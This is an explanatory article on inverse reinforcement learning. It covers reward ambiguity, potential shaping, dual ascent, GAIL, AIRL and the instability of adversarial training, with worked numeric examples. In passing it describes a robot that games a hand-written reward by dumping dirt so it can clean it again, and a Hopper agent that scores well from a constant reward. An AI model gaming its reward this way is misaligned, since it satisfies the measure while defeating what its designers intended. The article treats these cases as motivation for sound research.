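# Adversarial and non-adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: stability and approximation in recovering rewards

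## What does it mean to recover a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each state and action a number according to how desirable it is, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. The name covers both the problem and the methods for solving it (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

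Stuart Russell posed the problem in an extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell gave it a mathematical treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally and looked for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero for every state and action always does, but it is useless because it makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore proposed two heuristics for choosing a reward. They looked for the one that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, and they favoured simple rewards by using a penalty, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, that pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states.

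The problem matters for artificial intelligence because people can often demonstrate a goal that they cannot write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) pointed out how hard it is to specify a reward that balances several aims the way a driver does. Rewards written by hand can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. A machine that infers the goal from human behaviour avoids this mistake but faces the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that acts for a person through a sequence of tasks and tries to surprise them as seldom as possible. Two rewards that agree on everything demonstrated so far may call for different actions in the next task, so the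 agent has to choose between them.

### The setting

The usual model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, and the world then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The process also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35.

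A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a single run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

IRL replaces the reward function in this description with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from an agent. The literature calls this agent the expert, whether or not it performs well. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, stresses that these records contain states, actions and next states, but no rewards.

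One more quantity turns up in almost every method. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

Some authors, including Kang, multiply the occupancy measure ρ(s, a) by 1 − γ so that it sums to one. The measure is useful because a policy's expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs, which is linear in ρ. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, rely on an earlier theorem that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has therefore matched the expert's policy, and earns the same return under any reward.

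### One decision between L and R

Suppose the expert chooses between two actions, L and R, and then the episode ends. Over many episodes, it picks L 80% of the time.

The assumption of strict optimality works badly here. An agent that only maximises reward will mix two actions only when their rewards are equal, so we would infer from the record that r(L) = r(R). Under that reward, picking L half the time or never picking it would be just as good as what the expert did. The inferred reward therefore doesn't capture the expert's preference for L, which the record plainly shows.

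The soft-optimal policy avoids this. It maximises expected reward plus entropy, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. If p is the probability of L, the agent maximises

p · r(L) + (1 − p) · r(R) − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(L) − r(R). The odds of L over R are the exponential of the reward difference, so an expert with odds of 80 to 20 has a reward difference of ln 4 = 1.386. With r(L) = 1.386 and r(R) = 0, the 80/20 mix has an expected reward of 1.109 and an entropy of 0.500, for a total of 1.609. Always picking L gives a total of 1.386, as does tossing a fair coin.

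The figure of 1.386 depends on giving entropy a weight of one. With a weight of λ, the difference would be 1.386λ. The recorded choices don't determine λ, so the unit is a convention.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) treats the entropy term in the agent's objective as a model of error, which lets the learner explain the expert's poorer actions as random mistakes, with better actions more likely than worse ones. Economists reached the same formula through dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent always takes the best option, but the value of each option includes a random shock that the observer never sees. Kang proves that the two models give identical choice probabilities when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution centred at zero. In that case, no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish an expert who randomises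 from one who responds to hidden circumstances.

When an action has later consequences, its immediate reward is no longer enough, and a longer-run value Q takes its place:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of V(s′) over next states s′)

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations, and the third is the soft-optimal policy they imply. Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and acting soft-optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in s. The soft equations replace the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equations with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Nothing follows the choice between L and R, so Q equals r there, V is ln 5 = 1.609, and the policy chooses L with probability exp(1.386 − 1.609) = 0.8.

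### Different rewards, identical behaviour

The expert's choices determine only the difference between r(L) and r(R). For example, rewards of 1.386 and 0 fit those choices as well as 11.386 and 10 do.

Ng, Harada and Russell described a much larger family of invisible changes in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any function Φ of the state, a "potential", and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

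r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. Whatever the agent gains from the potential on entering a state, it gives back on leaving.

An example with two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9 shows how shaping can change a reward without changing behaviour. In A, the expert chooses between L, which leads to B, and R, which ends the episode. The only action in B also ends the episode. L earns 1.386 and the other actions earn 0, so the expert again picks L 80% of the time. Now suppose B has a potential of −2, while A and the end of the episode have a potential of 0. The shaped reward is 1.386 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.414 for L, 0 − (−2) = 2 for leaving B, and still 0 for R. Choosing L is then worth −0.414 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.386, as before, so the expert still picks it 80% of the time. But anyone who read the shaped reward as a description of the expert's preferences would conclude that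 the expert dislikes L and likes B.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplication by a positive number may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result by showing that shaping remains the only harmless addition even for a designer who has certain knowledge of the transition probabilities. For soft-optimal policies, Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping is still harmless, but their theorem no longer allows multiplication. Doubling the reward difference in the L and R example to 2.773 would raise the share of L from 80% to 94%, which an observer could see.

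Adding a constant to every reward can also change behaviour when paths differ in length. Adding 1 has no effect in the single decision, but in the example with A and B it would raise the share of L to 91%, because the path through B has two actions and the other path has one. Gleave and Toyer mention Hopper, a simulated robot task in which a fixed positive reward at every step until the episode ends is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. A learner could therefore do well there with a reward that contains almost no information about the task.

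Shaping does not change behaviour, so it can reasonably be ignored if the only aim is to copy the expert in the same environment. But suppose L ended the episode instead of leading to B. A learner that had stored −0.414 as the worth of L would now pick it 40% of the time, while a learner using the original reward would still pick it 80% of the time. Reward recovery, in the sense of finding a reward that explains the expert, therefore requires more than imitation, though which further conditions determine the reward is a separate question.

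### The imitation gap

To choose between candidate rewards or policies, a method needs to measure how far the learner falls short of the expert. The standard measure is the imitation gap, which is the expert's expected return minus the learner's under a given reward. If the expert picks L 80% of the time, the learner picks it half the time, and L's reward is 1.386 higher than the alternative's, the gap is (0.8 − 0.5) × 1.386 = 0.416.

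The gap depends on the reward, and the true reward is missing. The usual response is to guard against the worst case. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, write the problem as

min over π, max over r:  (expert's expected reward) − (learner's expected reward + learner's entropy)

The reward is chosen to widen the gap between the expert's expected reward and the learner's, and the policy is chosen to limit how wide that gap can get. For two actions, L and R, let d be the reward for L minus the reward for R, and let p be the learner's probability of choosing L. The expert chooses L with probability 0.8, so the expected-reward part of the objective is (0.8 − p) · d. If the policy is fixed first at p = 0.5, raising d can make the gap arbitrarily large. Only a policy that matches the expert, with p = 0.8, prevents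 this, because the gap is then zero for every d.

One can also choose the reward first and then take the soft-optimal policy for it. The objective then depends only on d and equals 0.8d − ln(1 + eᵈ). It has a single peak at d = 1.386, where its value is −0.500. This value is both minus the entropy of the expert's policy and the average log-probability of the expert's choices, and the non-adversarial methods build on this equality.

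Both orders lead to the same policy, in this example and more generally. Gleave and Toyer warn that the matching problem is not convex in general when written in terms of policies, so the usual guarantees of convex optimisation do not apply directly. Ho and Ermon make the problem convex by writing it in terms of occupancy measures. The best reward and the best policy then form a saddle point, where changing either one alone cannot improve its own objective. When the reward is unrestricted, the policy at that point has exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

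### Classical dual ascent

The early algorithms approached this saddle point by solving a reinforcement learning problem repeatedly. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from the kerb in a driving task. Expected return is then a weighted sum of expected feature totals, so a learner whose totals match the expert's earns the same return whatever the weights are. Their method looks for weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far, solves the reinforcement learning problem for those weights, adds the resulting policy to the collection and repeats. After a small number of iterations, it produces a policy that performs close to the expert on the expert's unknown reward, although Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that it may never recover that reward.

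Many policies can match the same feature totals, so Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes this choice as "the least biased explanation of the data". Ziebart's first version, in 2008, suits worlds in which each action has only one possible outcome. The 2010 version uses causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it has seen by the time it makes each one.

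The difference matters when the environment is random. In an example that Gleave and Toyer simplify from Ziebart's thesis, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a long but certain path, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Extended to this case, the 2008 formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose for a penalty of ln 2 = 0.693, and with a low enough discount factor it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut. But the agent can't control the outcome, and before discounting the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average.

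The causal version leads to a procedure that Ho and Ermon identify as dual ascent. The original (or "primal") problem is to maximise entropy subject to matching the expert. The reward enters as a set of prices on failing to match, the "dual" variables, and the procedure adjusts the prices until the mismatch disappears:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equations completely for the current reward. This is the inner loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning run.
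2. Work out how often the resulting policy visits each state-action pair.
3. Raise the reward where the expert goes more often than the learner, and lower it where the learner goes more often, in proportion to the difference.
4. Repeat until the visit frequencies agree.

Here is the procedure on the L and R example, with both rewards starting at zero and a step size of one.

| Reward updates | r(L) | r(R) | Difference | Learner's share of L | Expert's share minus learner's |
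|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| 1 | 0.300 | −0.300 | 0.600 | 64.6% | 15.4 points |
| 2 | 0.454 | −0.454 | 0.909 | 71.3% | 8.7 points |
| 3 | 0.542 | −0.542 | 1.083 | 74.7% | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 0.684 | −0.684 | 1.368 | 79.7% | 0.3 points |
| Limit | 0.693 | −0.693 | 1.386 | 80.0% | 0 |

The steps shrink as the learner approaches the expert. The individual rewards end at 0.693 and −0.693 only because they started at zero. If both had started at 10, they would have ended at 10.693 and 9.307, with the same difference.

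The table uses the expert's exact share of 80%, but a real learner has only a finite sample. A sample of ten decisions by this expert contains no R about one time in nine. The learner would then try to match a share of 100%, which no finite reward difference can produce, so the difference would grow without limit. Ho and Ermon describe the same problem in large environments, where the demonstrations miss most state-action pairs and exact matching would prevent the learner from visiting any of them. They add a penalty on the reward, so that in effect the policy only has to come close to the expert's frequencies.

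Finite data is a problem for every kind of IRL, but the heavy computation in step 1 is particular to this procedure. For L and R, the inner loop is one line of arithmetic. With many states, the learner has to sweep through the soft Bellman equations repeatedly, and Kang's analysis guarantees only that each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, it can take about 460 sweeps to cut the error a hundredfold, all for one update of the reward. Where the states are continuous or the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner can't do these sweeps, and the inner loop becomes a full training run by trial and error. Gleave and Toyer call this "extremely expensive", since the learner must repeat it every time the reward changes. Ho and Ermon make the same complaint, that dual ascent is a good method when the inner problem is easy, but the inner problem here is reinforcement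 learning, which is hard.

According to *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026), classical dual ascent guarantees monotonic improvement, meaning that performance never gets worse from one iteration to the next. The guarantee depends on the full inner loop, because the comparison in step 3 gives the right direction for changing the reward only if the policy is the soft-optimal one. Still, it seems wasteful to solve a problem completely for a reward that is about to change, and later methods avoid doing so in two ways.

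Adversarial methods treat the min-max problem as a game. A discriminator, a classifier trained to tell expert data from learner data, provides the reward signal, and the policy takes a limited step in response before the discriminator changes again. Neither side fully solves its problem. According to Diwan and colleagues, such methods avoid the inner loop's computation but are less stable and lose the steady improvement of dual ascent.

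Non-adversarial methods fit the reward directly to a single objective. Chen and colleagues' general scheme alternates one round of policy improvement with one small step on the reward, in the direction given by the difference in visit frequencies in the table. After one round, the policy is only roughly soft-optimal for the current reward, so the direction of the step is only roughly right. The convergence results that Chen and colleagues quote for this scheme, however, assume that the policy is exact. Chen and colleagues call the method with the full inner loop "adversarial IRL" because it solves the same min-max problem, whereas Diwan and colleagues use "adversarial" only for methods with a discriminator.

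## How do adversarial methods learn a reward?

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) grew out of the penalty on the reward that Ho and Ermon used to cope with finite data. They proved that fitting a penalised reward by IRL, and then training a policy on that reward, gives the same policy as one direct minimisation:

min over π:  (distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures) − (entropy of π)

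The penalty determines how this distance is measured. With no penalty, the learner must match the expert's behaviour exactly. If the penalty allows only weighted sums of known features, the result is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which can fail to imitate the expert when no such sum explains the behaviour. GAIL's penalty allows any positive reward function, but grows steeply when the reward for the expert's actions approaches zero. Ho and Ermon chose it because it lets a classifier compute the distance.

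### From a reward step to a discriminator

Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, when expert and learner supply equal amounts of data. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, with D high on the learner's data.) GAIL's objective is

min over π, max over D:  E_expert[ln D(s, a)] + E_learner[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λ · (entropy of π)

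For a fixed policy, the best D maximises ρ_E ln D + ρ_π ln(1 − D) at each pair, where ρ_E and ρ_π are the two occupancy measures. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

ln(D* / (1 − D*)) = ln(ρ_E(s, a) / ρ_π(s, a))

The log-odds of the best discriminator are therefore the logarithm of the density ratio. They are positive for pairs the expert visits more often than the learner, and negative for pairs the learner visits more often. The reward step in dual ascent has the same sign, since it uses the difference between the same two frequencies. A neural network can estimate the ratio from samples, without a table of how often each pair occurs. Substituting D* into the objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus the constant 2 ln 2. This divergence is zero only when the measures are equal.

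Dual ascent solves for the policy completely and then moves the reward a little. GAIL's derivation does the reverse, with a discriminator at its optimum and a policy that moves a little. This removes the inner loop because of a standard fact about maxima. A small change in the policy also changes which discriminator is best, but near a maximum that second effect is negligible. The gradient for the policy is then the ordinary policy gradient with the discriminator held fixed. The algorithm repeats three steps:

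1. Run the current policy and record the pairs it visits.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, using those pairs and the expert's.
3. Treat −ln(1 − D) as the reward and take one policy step.

The derivation assumes an optimal discriminator, but one gradient step does not bring the discriminator to its optimum. Ho and Ermon updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy, so that noise in the gradient cannot move it far in the wrong direction.

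GAIL was tested on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On a humanoid walking task, it matched the expert at every dataset size tested, whereas behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, stayed below 60% of the expert's performance. On a reaching task, cloning needed less expert data than GAIL. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward, so it took roughly one full reinforcement learning run instead of many.

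### The discriminator on L and R

If the expert picks L 80% of the time and the learner picks it 50% of the time, the best discriminator gives L a value of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 and R a value of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286. The table shows how the discriminator changes as the learner changes.

| Learner's share of L | D(L) | D(R) | Log-odds for L | Log-odds for R | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
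| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 1.386 |
| 70% | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.134 | −0.405 | 0.539 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.471 | 0.667 | −0.118 | 0.693 | −0.811 |

In the first row, the log-odds for L and R differ by 1.386, which matches the expert's reward difference because the learner is equally likely to choose either action. The discriminator measures only how much more strongly the expert prefers L than the learner does, so the difference falls to zero when the learner reaches 80%. The reward in GAIL's third step, −ln(1 − D), starts at 0.956 for L and 0.336 for R but ends at 0.693 for both, so a new agent trained on the final discriminator would have no reason to prefer L.

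This means that GAIL alone does not recover a reward. That is not a defect in an imitation method; Ho and Ermon asked why one should learn a reward at all if the goal is to act like the expert.

In the last row, the signal changes sign after the learner overshoots. A learner that fully maximised the first row's signal would always pick L, and the next discriminator's signal would then strongly favour R. Small policy steps reduce this swing but do not guarantee stable training.

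### Keeping the reward: AIRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contest but changed the form of the discriminator. Their method, AIRL, uses

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where π is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities the system already knows, and f is the function to be learned. The log-odds are then f(s, a) − ln π(a | s). AIRL gives the policy these log-odds as its reward, and the average of −ln π is the policy's entropy, so the policy is maximising f plus entropy. This is the soft-optimal objective with f as the reward.

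When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator is again 0.5 everywhere. Here that requires exp(f) = π, and π now equals the expert's policy, so f = ln π_E. For L and R, f ends at ln 0.8 = −0.223 and ln 0.2 = −1.609. The difference of 1.386 remains because the term ln π accounts for what the learner has already learned. In this example the best f is the same in every row of the table. With many states, it also includes the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the learner's in each state, which disappears only when the frequencies match.

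The design comes from a 2016 proposal by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, in which the discriminator judged whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that this discriminator overfits easily and gives the policy a poor signal, so they applied the formula to single steps. The single-step version takes one term from the sum that makes up the trajectory's log-odds. Kang points out that this is not the exact classifier for one transition, which would have to account for every time and history that could have produced the transition. Its justification is that the resulting updates have the right form.

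### An advantage, and not yet a reward

The soft Bellman equations give ln π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). This difference is the advantage of an action, which is its long-run value minus the value of being in the state. The advantage shows how strongly the expert favours an action, but it doesn't separate the action's immediate reward from the later rewards it makes possible.

It is also something one can estimate without any contest. Kang notes that the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities is what economists already extract from choice data through a technique called Hotz–Miller inversion. In our example, counting the expert's choices would do. If AIRL is to recover more than that about the reward, the extra information has to come from its second device, which splits f into two parts:

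f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g is meant to be the reward, and h to absorb any potential-based shaping. The formula alone does not determine how f splits into g and h, as the two-state example from the previous section shows. In that example, L leads from A to B, every other action ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The expert's behaviour fixes f at −0.223 for L, −1.609 for R and 0 for leaving B. All four rows below reproduce those values, with h equal to zero at the end of the episode.

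| Version of g | g for L | g for R | g for leaving B | h(A) | h(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original reward | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 1.609 | 0 |
| The shaped reward | −0.414 | 0 | 2 | 1.609 | 2 |
| The advantage itself | −0.223 | −1.609 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A reward for states only | 0 | 0 | 1.540 | 1.609 | 1.540 |

No discriminator can tell these rows apart on the expert's data. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend letting g depend only on the state, which rules out the first three rows. They prove that this recovers the true reward up to a constant when the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment meets further conditions. If the true reward was for choosing L, as in the first row, the restriction wrongly assigns it to state B.

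Their results on small random environments with 16 states and four actions agree with the algebra. The true reward depended only on the state. AIRL recovered it when g was also restricted to the state, and returned a shaped advantage when g could depend on the action too.

Unrestricted AIRL imitated demonstrations about as well as GAIL. Given 50 demonstrations, it scored 1,239 to GAIL's 1,359 on a simulated four-legged "ant", and 1,840 to GAIL's 1,643 on a running "half-cheetah". The state-only version scored 892 on the half-cheetah, so restricting the reward to states, which helps to identify it, can make imitation considerably worse.

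### Moment matching as the general form

GAIL and AIRL both look for a function that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, put this idea in a general form. A moment is the average of some function over the states and actions that a policy visits. If the unknown true reward belongs to a class F of functions, the imitation gap under it can't exceed the largest gap under any member of F:

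imitation gap ≤ max over f in F:  (expert's expected total of f) − (learner's expected total of f)

Suppose F contains every reward between −1 and 1. If the learner chooses L and R equally often, the worst case is f(L) = 1 and f(R) = −1, which gives a gap of (0.8 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.6. The true reward difference of 1.386 gives a gap of 0.416, which is below this worst case. Classical feature matching is one instance of this game, and GAIL uses a closely related one, with a classifier's logarithmic score in place of the difference in averages.

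The framework also shows how acting in the environment helps the learner. Swamy and colleagues use the example of a "cliff", where one wrong action traps the agent for the rest of the episode. If an episode has 100 steps and the learner makes this mistake on the first step 10% of the time, it loses about 10 steps' worth of reward on average. Behavioural cloning measures the learner's errors only in states the expert visited, where this mistake amounts to an average error of 0.001 per step. A discriminator receives the learner's own runs, in which the learner spends 10% of all steps at the bottom of the cliff.

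If the average error per step is ε and the episode lasts T steps, matching reward moments keeps the imitation gap to order εT. For methods that work only from the expert's recorded states, the worst-case gap is at least order εT². The εT result covers any algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium of the game, but it doesn't show that a particular algorithm will find one. Because the result concerns the policy's performance, a learner can satisfy it without identifying the expert's reward.

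### Cheaper policy steps

Later methods mostly kept the contest but tried to make the policy step more efficient. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) replaced GAIL's policy update with off-policy reinforcement learning, which reuses experience recorded by earlier policies. This reduced interaction with the environment by a factor of ten on average. They also identified a bias in the usual adversarial rewards and designed a reward to remove it. A reward of −ln(1 − D), for example, can create such a bias because it is always positive, so the agent collects more reward in a longer episode whatever it does.

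A learner that reuses data still has to explore. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved that in the worst case standard IRL needs a number of interactions that grows exponentially with task length. A task with two actions and 20 steps has about a million possible action sequences. Because the demonstrations show which states are worth reaching, their method, FILTER, starts each of the learner's practice runs from a demonstration state with probability α, and in the usual way otherwise.

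If α is 1, each round needs only a polynomial number of interactions, but errors can again grow with T² because the learner may practise in states it cannot reach on its own. If α is 0, the method is ordinary adversarial imitation. Swamy and colleagues could prove little about values in between, because good performance on a mixture of starting states does not guarantee good performance on either kind. In their experiments, FILTER learned faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of five environments, with α set to 0.5 for locomotion and 1 for mazes. FILTER needs a simulator that can start from any state, which is seldom possible with a physical robot.

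Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that requirement. Their method, HyPE, estimates the long-run value of actions from a mix of the expert's transitions and the learner's own, so the learner trains on good behaviour before finding any itself.

The theory behind HyPE requires less of the policy step than dual ascent does. The first row of the L and R table shows why this can be enough. Under those log-odds, the learner's average reward is −0.223 and the expert's is 0.193, while always choosing L would earn 0.470, so a learner that maximizes this reward overshoots the expert. Ren and colleagues prove that the learner only has to do as well as the expert, on average over the sequence of rewards, provided that the reward updates do nearly as well as the best fixed reward in hindsight. Their proof is about imitation and allows rewards under which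 the expert is far from optimal, so a reward can be useful for training even if it explains the expert's behavior poorly.

HyPE reached expert performance with less interaction than FILTER on simulated locomotion tasks. When a four-legged robot had to navigate a large maze, FILTER and the other earlier interactive methods obtained no reward, and HyPE obtained some but still performed worse than behavioural cloning. HyPER, a variant that learns a model of the environment and restarts from expert states inside the model, performed better than behavioural cloning.

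FILTER's result of zero seems odd because the 2023 paper had reported record results on such mazes. Ren and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FILTER, explain that the strongest of those results also used expert data in the policy updates, which the earlier paper did not explicitly mention. FILTER's success in mazes therefore came partly from this use of expert data, which HyPE later isolated.

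### Their place in current work

All these methods predate 2025, and GAIL remains the usual point of reference. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, report that many recent methods are variations on GAIL or attempts to overcome its weaknesses. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, teaches GAIL as one of three foundational imitation methods. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites both GAIL and AIRL, and Chen and colleagues cite FILTER. These citations show that the methods are still discussed, but they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

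When GAIL serves as a baseline, the version matters. Swamy and colleagues compared FILTER with a version that is considerably harder to beat than the 2016 algorithm. It uses a different measure of distance, a newer policy optimiser, a penalty on the discriminator's gradient and a different update rule for both players.

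## Why does adversarial training become unstable, and what helps?

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, trained an off-policy version of GAIL on a simulated reaching task. Its return kept spiking even after matching the expert's. On a walking task, the return oscillated throughout training. In other experiments, some runs failed early and never recovered. These failures have several causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

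### Circling the solution

One cause needs neither an environment nor a neural network. Suppose one player chooses x to minimise the product xy, and another chooses y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither can gain by moving. Let both take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time:

x ← x − 0.1y

y ← y + 0.1x

The cross terms cancel when we square and add, so x² + y² becomes 1.01 times as large. The distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005, at every step, and by a factor of 1.64 over 100 steps. The players circle the solution and drift outwards. Smaller steps reduce the drift, but the players still circle. At a step size of 0.01, they need 1,000 steps to go as far around the solution, and their distance from it grows by a factor of only 1.05. If they take turns instead of moving together, they follow a closed loop and never reach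 the solution.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018), by Lars Mescheder, Andreas Geiger and Sebastian Nowozin, proves that this happens in a minimal generative adversarial network (GAN), the kind of model on which GAIL based its adversarial setup. Updating the generator and discriminator simultaneously is unstable in this minimal GAN at every learning rate. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) extends the result to a newer loss function. Even in the limit of infinitely small steps, the distance from the solution stays constant.

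The choice between L and R leads to the same kind of game over a product. Without entropy, the learner minimizes (0.8 − p) · d, where p is its share of L and d is the reward difference, while the reward is trained to maximize it. If p starts at 0.7 and d at zero, and both are updated with a step size of 0.1, the learner's share of L is 91.7% after 32 steps, 66.3% after 63 and 96.0% after 95.

Adding an entropy term damps this motion. The learner's step becomes 0.1 × (d − ln(p / (1 − p))), and the entropy term pulls p back more strongly the closer it gets to 0 or 1. Starting from p = 0.7 and d = 1.386, the learner's share of L rises to 75.4%, 78.2%, 79.4% and 79.9% over four steps, then stays within 0.3 percentage points of 80%.

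In GAIL, however, the entropy term also moves the resting point. In the matching game above, the reward difference can settle at 1.386 and offset the entropy term's pull toward an even choice. GAIL can't maintain such a difference because, once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator gives 0.5 everywhere. All actions then earn the same reward, and entropy alone pushes the learner away from the expert. A GAIL learner would come to rest at 75.9% for L with an entropy weight of 0.1, and at 60.6% with a weight of 1. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that GAIL's training with the entropy term does not converge to the expert's policy, even with unlimited data and model capacity. Setting the weight to zero makes the expert's policy a resting point again, but removes the damping and the incentive to explore.

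### What the convergence theorems cover

A circling learner can still be right on average. The first 63 policies in the undamped run range from 66% to 92% for L, but their mean is 80.0%. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) proves convergence for an average of this kind. The algorithm outputs a mixed policy, which picks one of the T training policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end. The largest imitation gap under any reward in the learner's class shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

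The theorem needs strong assumptions. The networks have two layers, and their width must grow at least as fast as T⁶, which is a trillion for T = 100, ignoring constants. The number of samples per round must also grow with T. The environment's transition probabilities must have a roughly linear form, and the ratio of the expert's visit frequencies to the learner's must stay bounded throughout training. That last condition would be hard to meet if the learner starts by missing most of the states the expert visits.

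This result is compatible with the negative one from Luo and colleagues. The objective that Zhang and colleagues analyse has no entropy term for the policy, and their guarantee applies to the mixture, whereas practitioners usually deploy a single policy from late in training. In 2020, Minshuo Chen and colleagues proved only that GAIL reaches a stationary point, which need not be the expert's policy. Other proofs of convergence to the expert's policy assume either linear dynamics with quadratic costs or a strongly concave objective.

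### A discriminator that is too strong or too weak

GAIL's policy earns a reward of −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's score. If the discriminator separates expert from learner behavior almost perfectly, D is close to zero for nearly everything the learner does, and the reward is almost flat, at 0.001 for D = 0.001 and 0.010 for D = 0.01. Near D = 1 the reward is steep, rising from 4.6 at D = 0.99 to 6.9 at D = 0.999. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain that an overconfident discriminator can give scores near one to poor transitions early in training, which causes sudden spikes in the reward.

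Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied how often this makes training fail. They compared GAIL with deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, to GAIL with stochastic policies. Over 11 repetitions on three simulated locomotion tasks, more than 36% of the deterministic runs diverged. All the stochastic runs converged, but they took about ten times as long.

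Their theorem treats a deterministic policy as the limit of a bell-shaped distribution over actions as its spread shrinks to zero. In that limit, the gradient grows without bound with probability at least equal to the chance that the learner misses the expert's action. If the spread stays fixed, the gradient stays bounded. Deterministic versions are popular because they need much less data, so avoiding them means using much more.

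If the discriminator is too weak, the policy can exploit its errors. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial training to language models, warns that a single discriminator update per policy step leaves the discriminator undertrained and its reward noisy. More updates reduce the noise, but too many make the discriminator too strong, and its rewards become flat or extreme again.

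### A reward that moves with the learner

Even a perfectly trained discriminator gives a reward that is valid only for the current learner, and for L and R that reward changes sign once the learner overshoots. A policy optimiser that estimates the long-run value of actions therefore always relies on outdated rewards.

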